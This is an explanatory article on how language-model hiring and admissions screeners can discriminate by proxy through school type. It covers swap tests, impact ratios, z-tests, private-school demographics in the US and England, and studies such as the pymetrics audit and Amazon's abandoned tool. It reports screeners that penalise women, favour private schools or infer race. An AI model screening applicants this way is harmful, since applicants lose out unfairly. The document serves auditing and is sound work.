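# Proxy discrimination by language-model screeners: school type, work history and how to audit for them

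## What proxy discrimination by a screener means

Proxy discrimination occurs when a decision disadvantages a legally protected group, such as women or a racial minority, because it relies on another feature that is more common in one group than in another. The feature might be a postcode, a break in employment or the type of school a person attended. In the mid-twentieth century, after American laws barred banks and insurers from using race, many refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods instead, which is known as redlining. The subject has come back because employers and universities now use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to sort applications. A screener is a language model, or a system built on one, that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects applicants before a person decides.

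Suppose two applicants for a trainee analyst job have the same grades, degree and summer internship. One went to a fee-paying private school and the other to a state school (a public school in American usage). The screener gives the private-school applicant 84 out of 100 and the other 79, and the employer interviews people who score above 80. Neither application mentions race or family income.

An auditor can check whether the school affects the decision with a swap test, which gives the screener two versions of one application that differ only in the school. If the private-school version does better, the screener is rewarding the school. Whether this is proxy discrimination depends on who goes to private schools in this pool of applicants, and on whether the school provides any information about an applicant's suitability for the job that the grades don't.

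### What a screener does with an application

The simplest screeners answer yes or no. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a study of fourteen models, the model is told to act as a hiring manager. It receives a job posting and one candidate's profile, and must reply with one word, "yes" to offer a phone interview or "no" to decline. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares four formats: a shortlist-or-reject decision, a suitability score from 0 to 100, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. When a model sees several résumés together, their order can change the outcome even if the qualifications stay the same. Employers may also mix formats. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), which covers freelancers on the Malt platform, mainly scores profiles one at a time, then repeats the analysis with profiles ranked in threes.

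Some systems use the model only to convert the job description and each résumé into lists of numbers, then rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to the job's. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated this with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions, treating the closest 10% as selected. In such a system, a school's name could change an applicant's rank without leaving any written reasoning for an auditor to read.

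Screening comes early in hiring, when there are the most applications, and the screener's output often decides the outcome. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications that went through pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on online games. These are not language models, but the step from score to decision is the same. Each applicant gets a score between 0 and 1, and anyone below 0.5 is labeled "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications got this label. With about 2,400 applications per position, employers were unlikely to look at those applicants again.

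*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 90% for the share of employers that "allegedly" use AI tools to filter and rank applicants. That figure covers AI tools in general, so the share using language models could be much lower.

In university admissions, staff more often use a ranking to support their decisions, for instance to choose which files to read first. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) trained ranking models (not language models) on resampled versions of the same admissions data. At most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%. This is a good reason not to read much into any single pair of applicants, so an auditor needs to compare many pairs and then look at groups.

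### Groups and selection rates

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. For American employers, Wilson and Caliskan list race, colour, religion, sex (including pregnancy, sexual orientation and gender identity), national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but is statistically associated with membership of a protected group.

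Social class does not appear on that list, and Britain's Equality Act 2010 leaves it out too. This omission matters a great deal for school type, because a private education most obviously indicates that somebody could pay the fees. An applicant rejected only for having gone to a state school has usually suffered no discrimination that the law recognises. The law becomes relevant only if the preference for private schools also disproportionately disadvantages, say, Black or disabled applicants. One can disagree with where the law draws this line. Sloan and Warner (2019) argue in *The Proxy Problem* that proxies raise questions about a level playing field that go far beyond protected groups. An auditor can report a class gap as well, provided the report doesn't present it as a breach of discrimination law.

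The basic measurement is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the screener passes. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Swisher gives a deliberately stark example in which a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, so the selection rates are 80% and 20%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, which is 0.25 for Black applicants in this example. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny.

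A low impact ratio can be due to chance. If a screener passes four of five men and three of five women, the ratio is 0.75, but passing one more woman would have closed the gap. So adverse impact, as Bommasani and colleagues apply the US standard, requires both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference in selection rates, meaning one that is unlikely to arise by chance alone. An auditor who finds adverse impact knows that a group is losing out, but not which feature is responsible or whether the employer has a good reason for using it.

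### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the US, is a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019), a set of lecture slides, describes disparate treatment as formal or intentional and disparate impact as unjustified or avoidable.

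A proxy can be involved in either disparate treatment or disparate impact. If an employer tells a screener to favour private schools in order to keep Black applicants out, that is disguised disparate treatment, as redlining was. If nobody thought about race but the screener favours private schools anyway, the claim is disparate impact, and the applicant does not have to prove intent. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary to the business, and the applicant can reply that a less harmful alternative would have met the same need.

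Unintentional proxy discrimination is probably more worrying than the deliberate kind. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, that consciously prejudiced employers have little to gain from hiding discrimination behind elaborate statistics, because discrimination is already hard to prove. They expected accidental discrimination to be far more common and easier to miss. For example, a model trained on an employer's past decisions can learn to mark down graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges if the employer used to reject them.

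Deleting names and other explicit markers from an application isn't enough, because what remains may still reveal the applicant's group. Recoverability is how accurately someone can infer a protected characteristic from what is left. Wilson and Caliskan cite a recruiting tool at Amazon that marked down graduates of all-women's colleges, and they note that places and word choice also provide clues. They think removing every clue is infeasible and sometimes unwise, because the same line of a résumé is often both a clue and an achievement, such as the presidency of a women's engineering society.

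The games pymetrics uses to screen applicants contain no overt demographic information, and the company tries to remove bias from each model. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. This is evidence against relying on the absence of demographic information to prevent discrimination, but it does not prove that a particular proxy was involved, because it does not show which features of play produced the gap.

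### Two meanings of "proxy"

The word "proxy" has two meanings, and arguments about schools tend to switch between them. In discrimination law, a proxy stands in for a protected group, as a postcode can for race. In measurement, a proxy stands in for something the decision-maker wants to know but can't observe. For example, employers can't observe how well an applicant will do the job next year, so they look at grades or references.

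A proxy meant to measure a trait can do harm even when nobody is looking for group membership. Swisher cites a widely used American health-care algorithm that used past spending as a proxy for medical need, and so assigned Black patients lower risk scores. The two kinds of proxy can also form a chain. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) give an example in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, in which a job calls for tall people, the employer has no data on height, and the law forbids the use of sex. A model might then use applicants' viewing habits as a proxy for sex, which is itself a proxy for height.

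School type can be both kinds of proxy. An employer may see a well-known private school as a sign of good teaching or of confidence with clients, and may be partly right, but the school may also have few Black pupils. Barocas and Selbst similarly objected that employers give enormous weight to a college's reputation although it may reveal very little about job skills, and that members of some protected groups graduate from the favoured colleges at lower rates. They explained that employers still rely on reputation because a credential is free to read, while finding out what someone can do is expensive.

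The two applicants at the start have matching grades, degrees and internships. Any effect of good teaching on the first applicant's grades is already on the form. The school's name therefore deserves extra points only if it indicates some quality that the form doesn't record. The employer ought to be able to name that quality and show that it matters in the job.

The same reasoning can be used to split a group gap across a whole pool of applicants into two parts. The qualification path runs through job-relevant qualifications, and the proxy path, which some papers call the redlining path, runs through features that are not job-relevant. Deciding which features belong on which path requires judgement about the job as well as statistics.

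### Does every correlated feature count?

The scholarly discussion largely starts from *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article on how data mining can discriminate without anyone meaning it to. In a passage that Prince and Schwarcz quote, Barocas and Selbst observe that criteria which are "genuinely relevant" to a rational decision may also be reliable proxies for membership of a protected group. In testimony the year before, they said there was no obvious way to determine how strong a correlation must be before it is worrying, or how relevant a feature must be to excuse it. Their example was Evolv, a company that found distance from home to work to be one of the best predictors of staff turnover, but dropped it because where people live in America is so closely tied to race.

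Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination more narrowly. A practice that harms a protected group qualifies only if its usefulness to the decision-maker comes at least partly from that harm. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which are genetic and linked to certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it is a sign of genetic risk, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. Black customers are harmed too, but membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already took race into account. The racial harm is therefore a side effect, which makes it disparate impact rather than proxy discrimination.

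Applied to schools, Prince and Schwarcz's test would hold race constant and check whether school type still predicts job performance. If it no longer does, it was standing in for race. The test is clear but awkward to use on a screener, because it is meant for models trained to predict a known outcome, such as insurance claims. An employer that gives applications to a general-purpose language model usually hasn't trained it on the performance of its own staff, so there may be no outcome to test against. For the same reason, their argument that models trained to predict an outcome will inevitably find substitutes for a forbidden trait doesn't carry over directly. A language model may favor a school simply because of how people write about it.

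Swisher, by contrast, looks only at the results. The proposed test uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example with 400 white and 100 Black applicants recommended, the model's output carries about 0.278 bits of information about race, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that the output reveals race completely. Above some ceiling, perhaps 0.1 bits, the law would presume proxy discrimination, and the employer would have to justify the system, even if no one had identified which feature acted as the proxy. However, a gap due entirely to real differences in qualifications would trigger the same presumption as one due to school names.

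*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares rival definitions and concludes that no single definition is correct. Its most useful distinction is between capacity, which is how accurately a feature can reveal the group, and use, which is whether the feature influences the decision. Almost any feature has a little capacity, and the amount depends on the population. A correlation can be strong across the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. A definition based on correlation alone would therefore condemn nearly every way of sorting people. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) likewise treats "proxy power" as a matter of degree, and proposes that courts ask whether a decision tool has less of it than the available alternatives.

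For auditing a screener, a proxy is best defined as any feature associated with a protected group, and proxy discrimination as what happens when the screener relies on that feature and the group loses out as a result. This definition is broader than Prince and Schwarcz's, but an auditor can check each part of it from outside, without knowing why the model works as it does. The employer's reasons can be weighed separately.

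An audit follows the same order. The auditor measures each group's selection rate, chooses which features of the application to examine, and runs swap tests on them. The auditor then separates the qualification path from the proxy path, judges whether the employer can justify the preference or could manage without it, and finally applies the law.

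## How a preference for private schools becomes a gap between groups

The trainee analyst example involved only two people. Across a pool of applicants, a preference for private schools can create a gap between protected groups in two ways.

A screener that uses school type can produce a gap between groups in two ways. In feature reward, it gives extra credit to anyone who went to a private school, whatever their race or sex, so a group in which a smaller share of applicants went to private school passes less often. In group inference, it infers from the school which group an applicant probably belongs to, and treats members of that group better or worse. A Black applicant from a private school gains from feature reward but could gain or lose from group inference, depending on how the model treats people it infers are Black.

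### Feature reward in an invented pool

A hypothetical screener receives 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 30% went to private school, compared with 10% in group B, and the groups are otherwise identical. The screener passes 60% of private-school applicants and 20% of state-school applicants.

In group A, the screener passes 180 of the 300 private-school applicants and 140 of the 700 from state schools, or 320 in total. In group B, it passes 60 of 100 and 180 of 900, or 240 in total. The selection rates are therefore 32% and 24%, and the impact ratio is 0.75, low enough to call for scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Yet the screener ignores group membership. It passes 60% of private-school applicants and 20% of state-school applicants in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the mix of schools.

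A screener with a milder preference might pass 50% of private-school applicants and 30% of the rest. The two groups' selection rates would then be 36% and 32%, a ratio of 0.89. That is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so an employer could use the screener for years without failing that test.

A group's selection rate is the state-school pass rate plus a bonus, which is the group's private-school share multiplied by the difference between the two pass rates. The state-school pass rate is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

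group gap = difference in private-school share × difference in pass rate

With the stronger preference, the gap between groups is 0.20 (the difference in private-school shares) × 0.40 (the difference in pass rate), or 8 percentage points. With the milder one, it is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 points. If either factor is zero, there is no gap. A swap test measures only the difference in pass rate, so the auditor has to get the private-school shares from the applicants. Because those shares vary between applicant pools, the same screener can be harmless in one pool and cause adverse impact in another.

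The impact ratio can fall even as the gap shrinks. If the employer has far more applicants than interview slots, the screener might pass 12% of private-school applicants and 3% of the rest. The two groups' selection rates would then be 5.7% and 3.9%, so the gap would shrink to 1.8 points but the ratio would fall to 0.68. The ratio depends on how many times as likely a private-school applicant is to pass, which is four times here and three times at pass rates of 60% and 20%. At 12% and 4%, it would be three times again and the ratio would return to 0.75.

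Raising the cutoff usually increases that multiple, even if the model's preference stays the same. If scores follow a bell curve within each type of school, and a private school adds 0.7 of a standard deviation (a measure of the spread of scores), a cutoff that passes half the state-school applicants passes about 76% of the private-school ones. The impact ratio is then 0.91. If the employer raises the cutoff until only 3% of state-school applicants pass, about 12% of private-school applicants still do, which gives the 0.68 above. An audit run at a generous cutoff can therefore badly understate the gap in a competitive round. The lowest the ratio can go is 0.33 (10% divided by 30%), which happens if the screener rejects every state-school applicant.

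Real groups differ in more than their schools, and a screener may reward several of those differences at once. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025), an audit of college admissions, found a slight preference for private high schools and much larger preferences for applicants who qualified for a fee waiver or were the first in their family to go to college. A group with few private-school applicants may have many who qualify for fee waivers, so it could be favored overall even though the preference for private schools works against it.

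### Group inference

Feature reward can create a gap between groups whenever the feature is more common in one group than in another. Group inference works only if the feature is a good clue to group membership, and attending a private school usually isn't. In the invented pool, 75% of private-school applicants belong to group A, but so do 44% of state-school applicants, so a model that guessed the group from school type alone would often be wrong.

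A model can infer much more about an applicant, most clearly their sex, from the name of a private school than from the fact that it is private. Boys make up about 51% of private-school pupils in the United States, according to *Characteristics of Private Schools in the United States* (Kincel, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), so rewarding private schools in general would hardly affect the balance between men and women. But about 12% of the country's private secondary schools are all-girls and 16% are all-boys, and the name of such a school often reveals the applicant's sex. A school's name often reveals religion too, since 76% of American private-school pupils attend schools with a religious orientation.

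Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested directly whether models infer an applicant's racial group from a university. They added one line to anonymised résumés, stating membership of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory), and the two colleges in each pair were in the same city and had broadly similar standing. The prompt also included a description of the employer, Meta, and an instruction not to discriminate. The models favoured the applicants linked to the historically Black colleges.

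By itself, that result could be feature reward, perhaps for Howard's reputation in technology. To test this, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of made-up texts to calculate how a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, differ on average between Black and white people. This gave them a "race direction". While the model processed the résumés, they moved every activation to the neutral midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The preference for the historically Black colleges largely disappeared. Since the direction came from texts that had nothing to do with these colleges, this is good evidence that the models were responding to race. It isn't conclusive, as Karvonen and Marks accept, because colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus. It is still conjecture that a model would infer race from the name of a fee-paying secondary school.

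The direction of the effect is hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks found a bias, it always favoured Black over white and female over male applicants. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also reports an advantage for Black and female candidates, but a penalty for disabled ones. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), however, Batista and Chintalapudi found that using male-coded rather than female-coded words raised the models' estimates in every combination of model and recruiter role they tried, while differences by race varied from model to model. In Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found better outcomes for men whose anonymised résumés carried Chinese or Caucasian markers than for women whose résumés carried Malay or Indian ones.

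The direction of a bias can also differ between older and newer models. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model among the fourteen in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. In later models the gap reversed and then moved towards zero. An auditor therefore can't assume that a bias has the same direction as in an older study, or even in an earlier version of the same screener.

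Feature reward and group inference can also cancel out. Suppose the screener in the invented pool recognises members of group B and passes 8 percentage points more of them from each type of school, raising their pass rates to 68% for private schools and 28% for state schools. Group B's overall selection rate rises to 32%, the same as group A's. The impact ratio is then 1, and checking selection rates would reveal neither problem. But state-school applicants have a 20% chance of passing if they are in group A and 28% if they are in group B, and in both groups they trail private-school applicants by 40 points. If the employer fixed only one of these problems, the two groups' selection rates would no longer be equal.

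### Who goes to private school in the United States

The formula uses the share of each group that went to private school. Statistics more often give the reverse, the share of private-school pupils who belong to each group, and the two are easy to confuse. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a US government agency, publishes both. According to NCES's *Private School Enrollment* (2024), 9% of all American pupils attended private schools in fall 2021. The table combines NCES's shares for the four largest groups with the pass rates from the invented pool.

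| Group | In private school | Selection rate at 60% and 20% | Impact ratio | Selection rate at 12% and 3% | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 24.8% | 1.00 | 4.1% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 10% | 24.0% | 0.97 | 3.9% | 0.96 |
| Black | 6% | 22.4% | 0.90 | 3.5% | 0.87 |
| Hispanic | 4% | 21.6% | 0.87 | 3.4% | 0.82 |

A preference for private schools lowers the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, as expected, and barely affects Asian applicants. The effect may be smaller than readers expect. Even when private-school applicants are four times as likely to pass, every ratio stays above 0.8. For school type alone to push the Hispanic ratio below 0.8, private-school applicants would have to be about 4.6 times as likely to pass. For the Black ratio, they would have to be about 6.6 times as likely.

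The reason is that private schooling is uncommon in every group. White pupils are three times as likely as Hispanic pupils to attend a private school (12% against 4%). That is the same ratio as between groups A and B (30% against 10%), but the lower shares allow a much smaller gap. However, national shares are a poor guide to any one employer's applicants. A bank that recruits mainly at a few expensive universities could easily have a pool more like the invented one.

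More recent figures show the same pattern. Kincel and colleagues report that private-school pupils in 2023–24 were 62.7% white, 13.4% Hispanic, 9.7% Black and 6.4% Asian. According to NCES, public-school pupils in fall 2023 were 43.7% white, 29.5% Hispanic, 14.9% Black and 5.6% Asian. White pupils are therefore overrepresented in private schools, as are Asian pupils to a slight degree.

The racial and ethnic makeup of private schools also varies by type. Hispanic pupils make up 18.9% of enrolment at Catholic schools but 8.8% at other religious schools. At private special-education schools, 18.6% of pupils are Black, a higher share than in public schools. At ordinary nonsectarian schools, probably the closest match to what an employer means by a good private school, 11.9% of pupils are Asian, about twice their share in public schools. A screener that scores well-known nonsectarian schools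 higher would therefore produce different gaps from one that does the same for any school labelled Catholic. An auditor should calculate each group's share of enrolment at the schools the model actually scores higher.

### England and Wales

In England the gap seems to reverse, at least for minorities taken together. The best evidence comes from the Independent Schools Council (ISC), whose member schools teach about 480,000 of England's 560,000 independent-school pupils. ISC (2026) reports that 43.0% of pupils at its English schools in 2025 came from minority ethnic backgrounds, compared with 38.7% in state-funded schools. This means ISC schools taught about 4.8% of the minority ethnic pupils in the comparison and 4.0% of the White British ones. Both shares are underestimates because schools don't record every pupil's ethnicity, but they suggest that a preference for private schools would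 slightly favour minority applicants as a whole. If 60% of private-school applicants and 20% of state-school applicants passed, the impact ratio for White British applicants would be about 0.99, which is no practical difference.

This result is weak evidence because it combines all minority ethnic pupils into one figure. The Department for Education's *Schools, pupils and their characteristics* defines a minority ethnic pupil as anyone not classified as White British, which puts a Polish or Irish pupil in the same category as a Black Caribbean or Bangladeshi one. ISC's comparison doesn't break the figure down by group, and the department can't do so because independent schools send it only totals, without ethnicity. Private schools could have few Black Caribbean pupils and many Chinese pupils, and the combined figure would not show either.

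Overseas pupils may also account for part of the difference. In 2025, 4.7% of ISC pupils were non-UK pupils whose parents lived abroad, most often in mainland China or Hong Kong. If the ethnicity figures include these pupils and nearly all of them count as minority ethnic, leaving them out would lower the minority ethnic share from 43.0% to about 40%. The share is also uncertain because schools supplied ethnicity data for only 74% of pupils in 2026.

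The effect of a preference for private schools may also differ by region. London has about a fifth of all ISC pupils, and minority ethnic pupils make up 62% of those in London whose ethnicity is on record. ISC partly attributes the national result to this. But a London employer draws mostly on London applicants. If more than 62% of the city's state-school pupils come from minority ethnic backgrounds, a preference for private schools would disadvantage minority applicants there, even though it favours them slightly in the national figures.

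The ethnic mix of ISC schools has also changed since many applicants were pupils. The minority ethnic share was 22.8% in 2009, when someone now aged 30 was about 13, and had risen to 42.2% by 2026. An auditor who uses this year's school census for a pool of experienced applicants is therefore using figures for the wrong generation.

Wales offers a third, rougher comparison. Minority ethnic pupils make up 30% of those with recorded ethnicity at ISC's Welsh schools, while about 9% of the whole Welsh population belonged to groups other than White British in the 2021 census. The difference among Welsh applicants is likely to be smaller, because children are more ethnically diverse than the population as a whole and about 15% of pupils at these schools board, many of them probably from abroad. Still, the direction of the difference appears to match England's rather than America's.

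### Where the preference comes from

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' biases tied to educational institutions were more common than those tied to gender or race. This finding doesn't show where the biases come from, and some possible sources have much more evidence behind them than others.

The most obvious possible source of the preference is the text on which developers first train a model. People write about famous schools in connection with success, and a model that learns to predict such text will learn the connection. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as reviewers of academic papers, tested this by asking a model to invent CVs for scholars, given only a name, a field and an institution. The model gave scholars at prestigious institutions more publications and citations, and gave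 them tenure far more often. This shows that the association exists in the model, but not that it drives hiring decisions. The test was also about universities, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that the same process produces a preference for private secondary schools.

Such an association can be accurate on average and still mislead. ISC reports that in England, 59.0% of independent-school entries for A-level mathematics, an exam usually taken at 18, earned one of the top two grades, against 38.8% in state-funded institutions. A model that had learned this pattern would have some basis for predicting better mathematics from a private-school applicant whose grades were missing. When the grade is on the form, as it was for the two trainee analysts, school type no longer provides that basis.

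Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage called post-training. The evidence on whether this stage reduces bias is mixed. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared ten models before and after post-training. Afterward, they were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. Their decisions also became much more alike, probably because they gave similar weight to factors such as skills and college major. The share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The reversal over time in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* fits the idea that post-training changed how models treat race, but that study offers this only as a hypothesis. Neither study traced a preference for private schools to post-training. If post-training does produce one, the convergence between models is worrying, because a state-school applicant turned down by one employer's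 screener might meet the same preference at the next.

Past hiring decisions are another source, and the standard example is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the tool based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The models learned from about 50,000 terms on past résumés and gave applicants one to five stars. The training résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers'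 résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to those terms, but the people involved knew that the models might find other ways to sort applicants. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides being biased, the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. It is unclear how much harm it did. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

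The case fits Barocas and Selbst's warning about models that learn from an employer's past, but it is weaker evidence about today's screeners. Amazon's models learned from Amazon's applicants, whereas an employer using a general-purpose language model may give it no hiring records. The same risk applies if the employer trains the model further on past decisions or puts successful employees' CVs in the prompt as examples of what to look for. If most of those employees went to private schools, the model could plausibly treat the school as part of the pattern, though the Amazon case doesn't establish this because it involved a different kind of model.

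Finally, the employer can introduce the preference through the prompt. A model told to favour leading private schools will presumably do so, and an auditor can find that instruction by reading the prompt. The effect of ordinary wording is harder to judge. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture to a prompt, one model's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. They suspected the description's language about diversity, but the bias was similar in size when they removed that language and tested three other models. Asking for a brief explanation before each decision eliminated the gap in the Meta tests, but it returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

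Details in a prompt that mention no group can still change how much weight a model gives to signs of social background. Nghiem and colleagues found that stating a college's exact acceptance rate strengthened the preference for fee-waiver applicants in two models, Gemma and Mistral, and weakened it in a third, Qwen. Phrases such as "polished communicator" or "strong academic pedigree" might bring out a preference for private schools. This is still a guess, but an employer can check by running the same applications with and without the phrase.

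## Measuring whether groups pass at different rates

The auditor first counts, for each job, how many people from each protected group applied and how many of them the screener passed. This requires a record of every application that includes the decision, the position and the applicant's group, preferably self-reported.

It also helps to record the date, employer, model identifier and raw score for each application, as in the table Bommasani and colleagues used. With raw scores, an auditor can recalculate selection rates at a stricter cutoff, where the impact ratio is often lower. With the model identifier, the auditor can separate decisions made by different versions of a screener. For a language model, the record should also include the prompt. The group data should be stored where the screener can't read it.

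The auditor should count the screener's own decisions. If recruiters later advance some of the applicants it rejected, the people hired may look balanced even though the screener's output isn't. The auditor should also remove duplicate applications, because the statistical test below treats each application as separate evidence.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies issued in 1978. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows exceptions in both directions. A pass-rate ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the gap is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has drawn an unusual pool of minority or female candidates.

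The rule may soon lose its official status. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has moved to rescind its part of them, and National Law Review reports that the change is planned to take effect in January 2027. The calculation will still be useful to auditors if the rule loses its official status.

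OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, has said it generally would not pursue a case on a low ratio alone. Its standard test for chance is the two-proportion z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues also use. Let sA and sB be the two groups' selection rates, nA and nB their numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups combined. Then:

z = (sA − sB) ÷ √( p × (1 − p) × (1/nA + 1/nB) )

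The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same probability of passing, so z is the actual gap divided by that typical chance gap. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more is significant. If there were no underlying difference, a gap that large in either direction would occur about one time in twenty.

Suppose the invented pool has 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B, with the same mix of schools as before. With the stronger preference for private schools, the screener passes 192 people from group A (32%) and 96 from group B (24%). At the combined rate of 28.8%, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.9 percentage points. The actual gap is 8 points, so z is about 2.7. The impact ratio is 0.75, which counts as adverse impact. With the milder preference, the rates are 36% and 32%, z is about 1.3 and the ratio is 0.89, so the screener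 passes both tests.

A screener can pass both tests and still have the milder preference. With ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates, z would be about 4.1, so the gap would almost certainly be real, and group B would get about 160 fewer interviews because of it. The ratio would still be 0.89, so an auditor who relied only on the four-fifths rule would report nothing. The audit report should give the ratio, the z-score and the number of people affected.

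With few applicants, the z-test can miss large gaps. Suppose a job draws 300 applicants from group A, of whom 96 pass, and 30 from group B. If only 5 of those 30 pass, group B's rate is about half of group A's, yet z is only 1.7. The gap becomes significant only if 4 or fewer pass. Thirty is the minimum that Bommasani and colleagues used, following EEOC guidance, so their test could easily have missed a serious gap at a position. Even with the pool of 1,000, the test would give a significant result in only about four out of five hiring rounds with the same underlying rates.

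A finding of "no significant gap" therefore means little for a job with few applicants unless the number of applicants is reported with it. When there are too few selections to judge, the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) have the employer keep collecting data. An auditor can also combine several hiring rounds for one job, as long as the model, prompt and cutoff stayed the same. For very small counts, Fisher's exact test is better than the z-test, which is an approximation that needs reasonable numbers of passes and rejections in each group.

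### One vendor and 1,746 positions

The best evidence on real screening decisions comes from Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics. It covers 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The screeners scored applicants on 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability; they were not language models. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database, so the model in effect selected applicants who played like existing staff. The study still matters for language models because the gaps arose without any overt demographic information. A résumé usually gives a name, a school and often an address, so a language model receives much more information that can indicate an applicant's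 demographic group, though its gaps needn't be larger.

The table gives the results for the four largest racial groups. "Correction" refers to an adjustment for testing many positions at once.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications going to those positions, after correction |
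|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The adverse impact in the table appears when each position is tested separately. If an auditor pools all the positions, the Black selection rate is 90% of the White rate, which is above the four-fifths threshold. An earlier pooled analysis by pymetrics researchers also found nothing that would call for scrutiny.

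The correction is needed because testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which tightens the threshold so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the significant results are false alarms. They add that the uncorrected figures may be equally relevant to enforcement, since a regulator may investigate selected employers.

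Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, shows how pooling jobs can hide gaps, using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In an invented case, 500 Black and 500 White people apply for each job. The tool passes 60% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants for the warehouse job, and the reverse for the finance job. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but both groups have a pooled pass rate of 50%.

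Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. For example, a warehouse screener might pass 60% of applicants from each group, and a finance screener 20% from each. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B apply to the warehouse, and the rest apply to finance, the pooled pass rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B.

The guidelines already suggest testing each job separately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2000) has employers keep adverse-impact information "for each job". Bommasani and colleagues recommend separate tests in audits of vendors too, although New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to let a vendor merge data from all its clients. Grouping similar jobs isn't safe either. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions by occupation, the ratio fell below 0.8 only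 in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on ten or fewer positions for each group.

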